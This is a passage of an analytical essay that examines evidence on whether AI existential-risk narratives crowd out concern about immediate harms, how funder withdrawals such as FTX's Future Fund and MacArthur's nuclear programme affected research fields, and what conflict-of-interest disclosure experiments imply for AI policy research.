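In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested one part of the crowding-out argument with three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

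The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

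The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
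| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it made them think AI was more capable of causing those harms too. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

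Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in Study 3, where participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not test whether the fall had come mainly from them. The article's title is a stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

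*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further than the evidence when it took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the experiments more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

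The narrower reading is right, because concern has no fixed total. A participant can rate their concern about both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a grantmaker with $10 million who gives $7 million to one has only $3 million for the other. If a newly worried public persuaded donors to increase the budget to $20 million, both subjects could gain. The survey results are consistent with either case. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas a legislator may hear from the same advisers for years.

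In a closer test, grant reviewers or congressional staff would read different briefings and then divide a fixed budget, or a fixed number of hearings, among subjects, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to another. Researchers would still need to check whether participants made similar choices at work.

Records of real budgets have a different problem, because one event can increase several kinds of spending at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led to more worry about existential risk. Someone who saw warnings and investment rise together could wrongly conclude that the warnings attracted the investors.

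### Three funders that withdrew

When a funder leaves, researchers may stop the work, find another funder or carry on unpaid. In American biomedicine, losing one grant often matters less than applicants fear. Between 1980 and 2000, winning a standard NIH grant of about $1.7 million increased a scientist's publications over the next five years by only about 7%, probably because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. But biomedical scientists have many funders besides the NIH, and the effect could be very different in a field with one dominant funder.

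Of three recent cases, the collapse of FTX in November 2022 best isolates the effect of funding, because the grantees' research did not cause the exchange to fail. Its Future Fund had committed roughly $160 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes by that September. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Its small grants programme and AI essay prizes stopped completely.

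Much of the field continued. Open Philanthropy invited applications from some of the stranded grantees, but paused most new commitments in the area while it decided how selective to be. Other things changed at almost the same time. Shares in Meta, the main source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen steeply that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The number of AI safety papers at leading conferences then grew quickly, but ChatGPT brought in new researchers and new donors, so the growth is weak evidence about whether the lost money had mattered.

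It would be more informative to compare grantees the Future Fund had paid before November with those it had approved but not yet paid. Suppose each group had 50 people, and two years later 40 of the first and 30 of the second still worked on AI risk (invented figures). The money would then have kept about ten people in the field, which is a measure of the fund's influence. Another 30 of the 50 would have stayed without it, which indicates how far the fund had selected people who were already committed. Clawback demands on the first group would complicate the comparison.

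In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to stop funding several subjects through Open Philanthropy. These included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. In online discussion, Moskovitz said he made the decision partly because supporting unusual causes took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to using money. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended grants in these areas, so the donor overrode the judgement of the people he relied on to find good causes.

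Work on digital minds continued. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the subject, launched later in 2024. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models and announced a research programme in 2025. That year Longview, Macroscopic and another philanthropy, the Navigation Fund, offered grants for research on digital sentience.

The loss of a dominant funder therefore does not always end research on a small subject, even one that many people find strange. But AI models were also becoming more lifelike, which would have attracted interest anyway, and nobody knows how much larger the field would be if Good Ventures had stayed. Some of the replacement money is also stakeholder funding, because it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in whether people think its models deserve protection.

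The funding change closest in subject to autonomous weapons is the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security. MacArthur had long been one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research. In 2021 it announced it would leave the field, and by 2023 it had made its final grants, ending its regular support for arms control groups and university centres. Other foundations, such as the Carnegie Corporation of New York, kept funding the field, as did the governments and arms companies that fund many nuclear think tanks.

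MacArthur's exit from nuclear funding is the weakest of the three natural experiments, because it followed a review of what the foundation's nuclear programme could achieve. If nuclear research later declined, the poor prospects that discouraged MacArthur might have discouraged researchers too. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could instead have increased research, because it made nuclear war a much more urgent subject.

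Researchers could still estimate the effect of losing MacArthur's money by comparing institutes that relied on it with institutes that did not. Suppose that 30% of publications in both groups questioned nuclear deterrence before 2021, and that the share later fell to 20% in the first group and 28% in the second. The war would have affected both groups, so the extra fall of eight percentage points in the first group would be a reasonable estimate. If arms companies had replaced the lost funding there, their money could explain part of the extra fall.

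New funding can be as informative about funders' influence as lost funding. The expected gifts from Anthropic's staff would allow a test of whether money changes what researchers study, if someone recorded now what they are working on.

### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

People who worry about funding often ask for disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on it. METR's rules, for example, require it to disclose conflicts it has not removed. Experiments suggest that disclosure can do harm as well as good.

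In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked some participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Others, who had a better view of the jar, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. Some of the advisers with this conflict of interest had to disclose it.

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers exaggerate more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. In an invented example, a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict says $24 and the listener believes it, so the listener's estimate is $4 too high. An adviser who has disclosed the conflict says $28. If the listener subtracts only $2, the estimate is $6 too high, and disclosure has made the error larger. If the listener subtracts $6, the error falls to $2.

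In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for this behavior. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel free to be more biased once they have disclosed their conflict of interest. The researchers also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. A legislator might likewise learn more from reading a company-funded report next to an independent one than from a note about who paid for the first.

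A later study by Deck and Tracy, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, partly supports these results. It used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can still worsen a conflict of interest, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Policy experts compete for attention, but a legislator who wants an unreleased AI model evaluated may have only one or two evaluators to choose from.

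Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the perverse effects in some of these experiments. But they argue that disclosure appears most helpful in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the criticism seems fair because a think tank analyst who sincerely believes a conclusion that suits the funder doesn't give readers that clue.

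These findings are not a good argument for keeping funding secret. A listener in these experiments deals with one adviser on one occasion, but published funding records also let journalists and researchers compare hundreds of reports. The Cochrane review could not have been done if drug trials had not named their sponsors.

### How far this applies to policy research

Medical reviewers can tell which result a sponsor wants, because the sponsor sells the drug. It is much harder to tell which result a funder of AI policy research wants. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing in 2023, for example, so a report in favour of licensing could have pleased one and annoyed the other. Two coders who disagreed about a funder's interests would calculate different ratios from the same reports.

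A philanthropy may have no product to sell. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that beliefs and past experience, which everyone has, differ from financial ties, and that industry money acts as "a megaphone" for the sponsor's interests. This distinction counts in favor of a foundation that gains nothing when AI looks dangerous. But a large grant can also amplify a sincere belief, and the drug trial reviews cannot show how strongly, because the reviewers studied companies.

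Drug companies also run many of the trials they pay for, whereas a foundation that gives a think tank unrestricted money does not write the think tank's reports. The comparison with drug companies better fits AI companies' relationships with evaluators, and a defence ministry's relationships with analysts who need its data on autonomous weapons.

The coin experiments assume that someone will eventually count the coins. Advisers who learn that exaggeration gets found out may become more careful, and clients can drop advisers who were wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI in this way. Analysts of autonomous weapons could get some feedback from data on error rates and battlefield incidents, if armed forces released it, but no error rate would settle whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill.

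Evidence on how funding affects researchers' topics is easier to apply to AI safety and governance than evidence on how it affects their findings. A researcher can record whether an analyst moved from autonomous weapons to loss of control without deciding which danger is greater. The size of the effect will differ, because Myers studied laboratory scientists with many possible funders. But his method of comparing winning and losing applicants with nearly identical scores would work for any grantmaker that kept and released its scores.

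In medicine, the Cochrane reviewers checked whether a study's conclusions fitted its own results, which does not require knowing the right answer. Coders who could not see the funder could do the same for reports on AI, by checking whether each recommendation followed from the report's evidence. They would probably agree about a report that tested one model and drew a conclusion about every military system. They would agree less often about a report that found a small chance of catastrophe and recommended a ban, because whether the ban follows depends on how much risk a person will accept.
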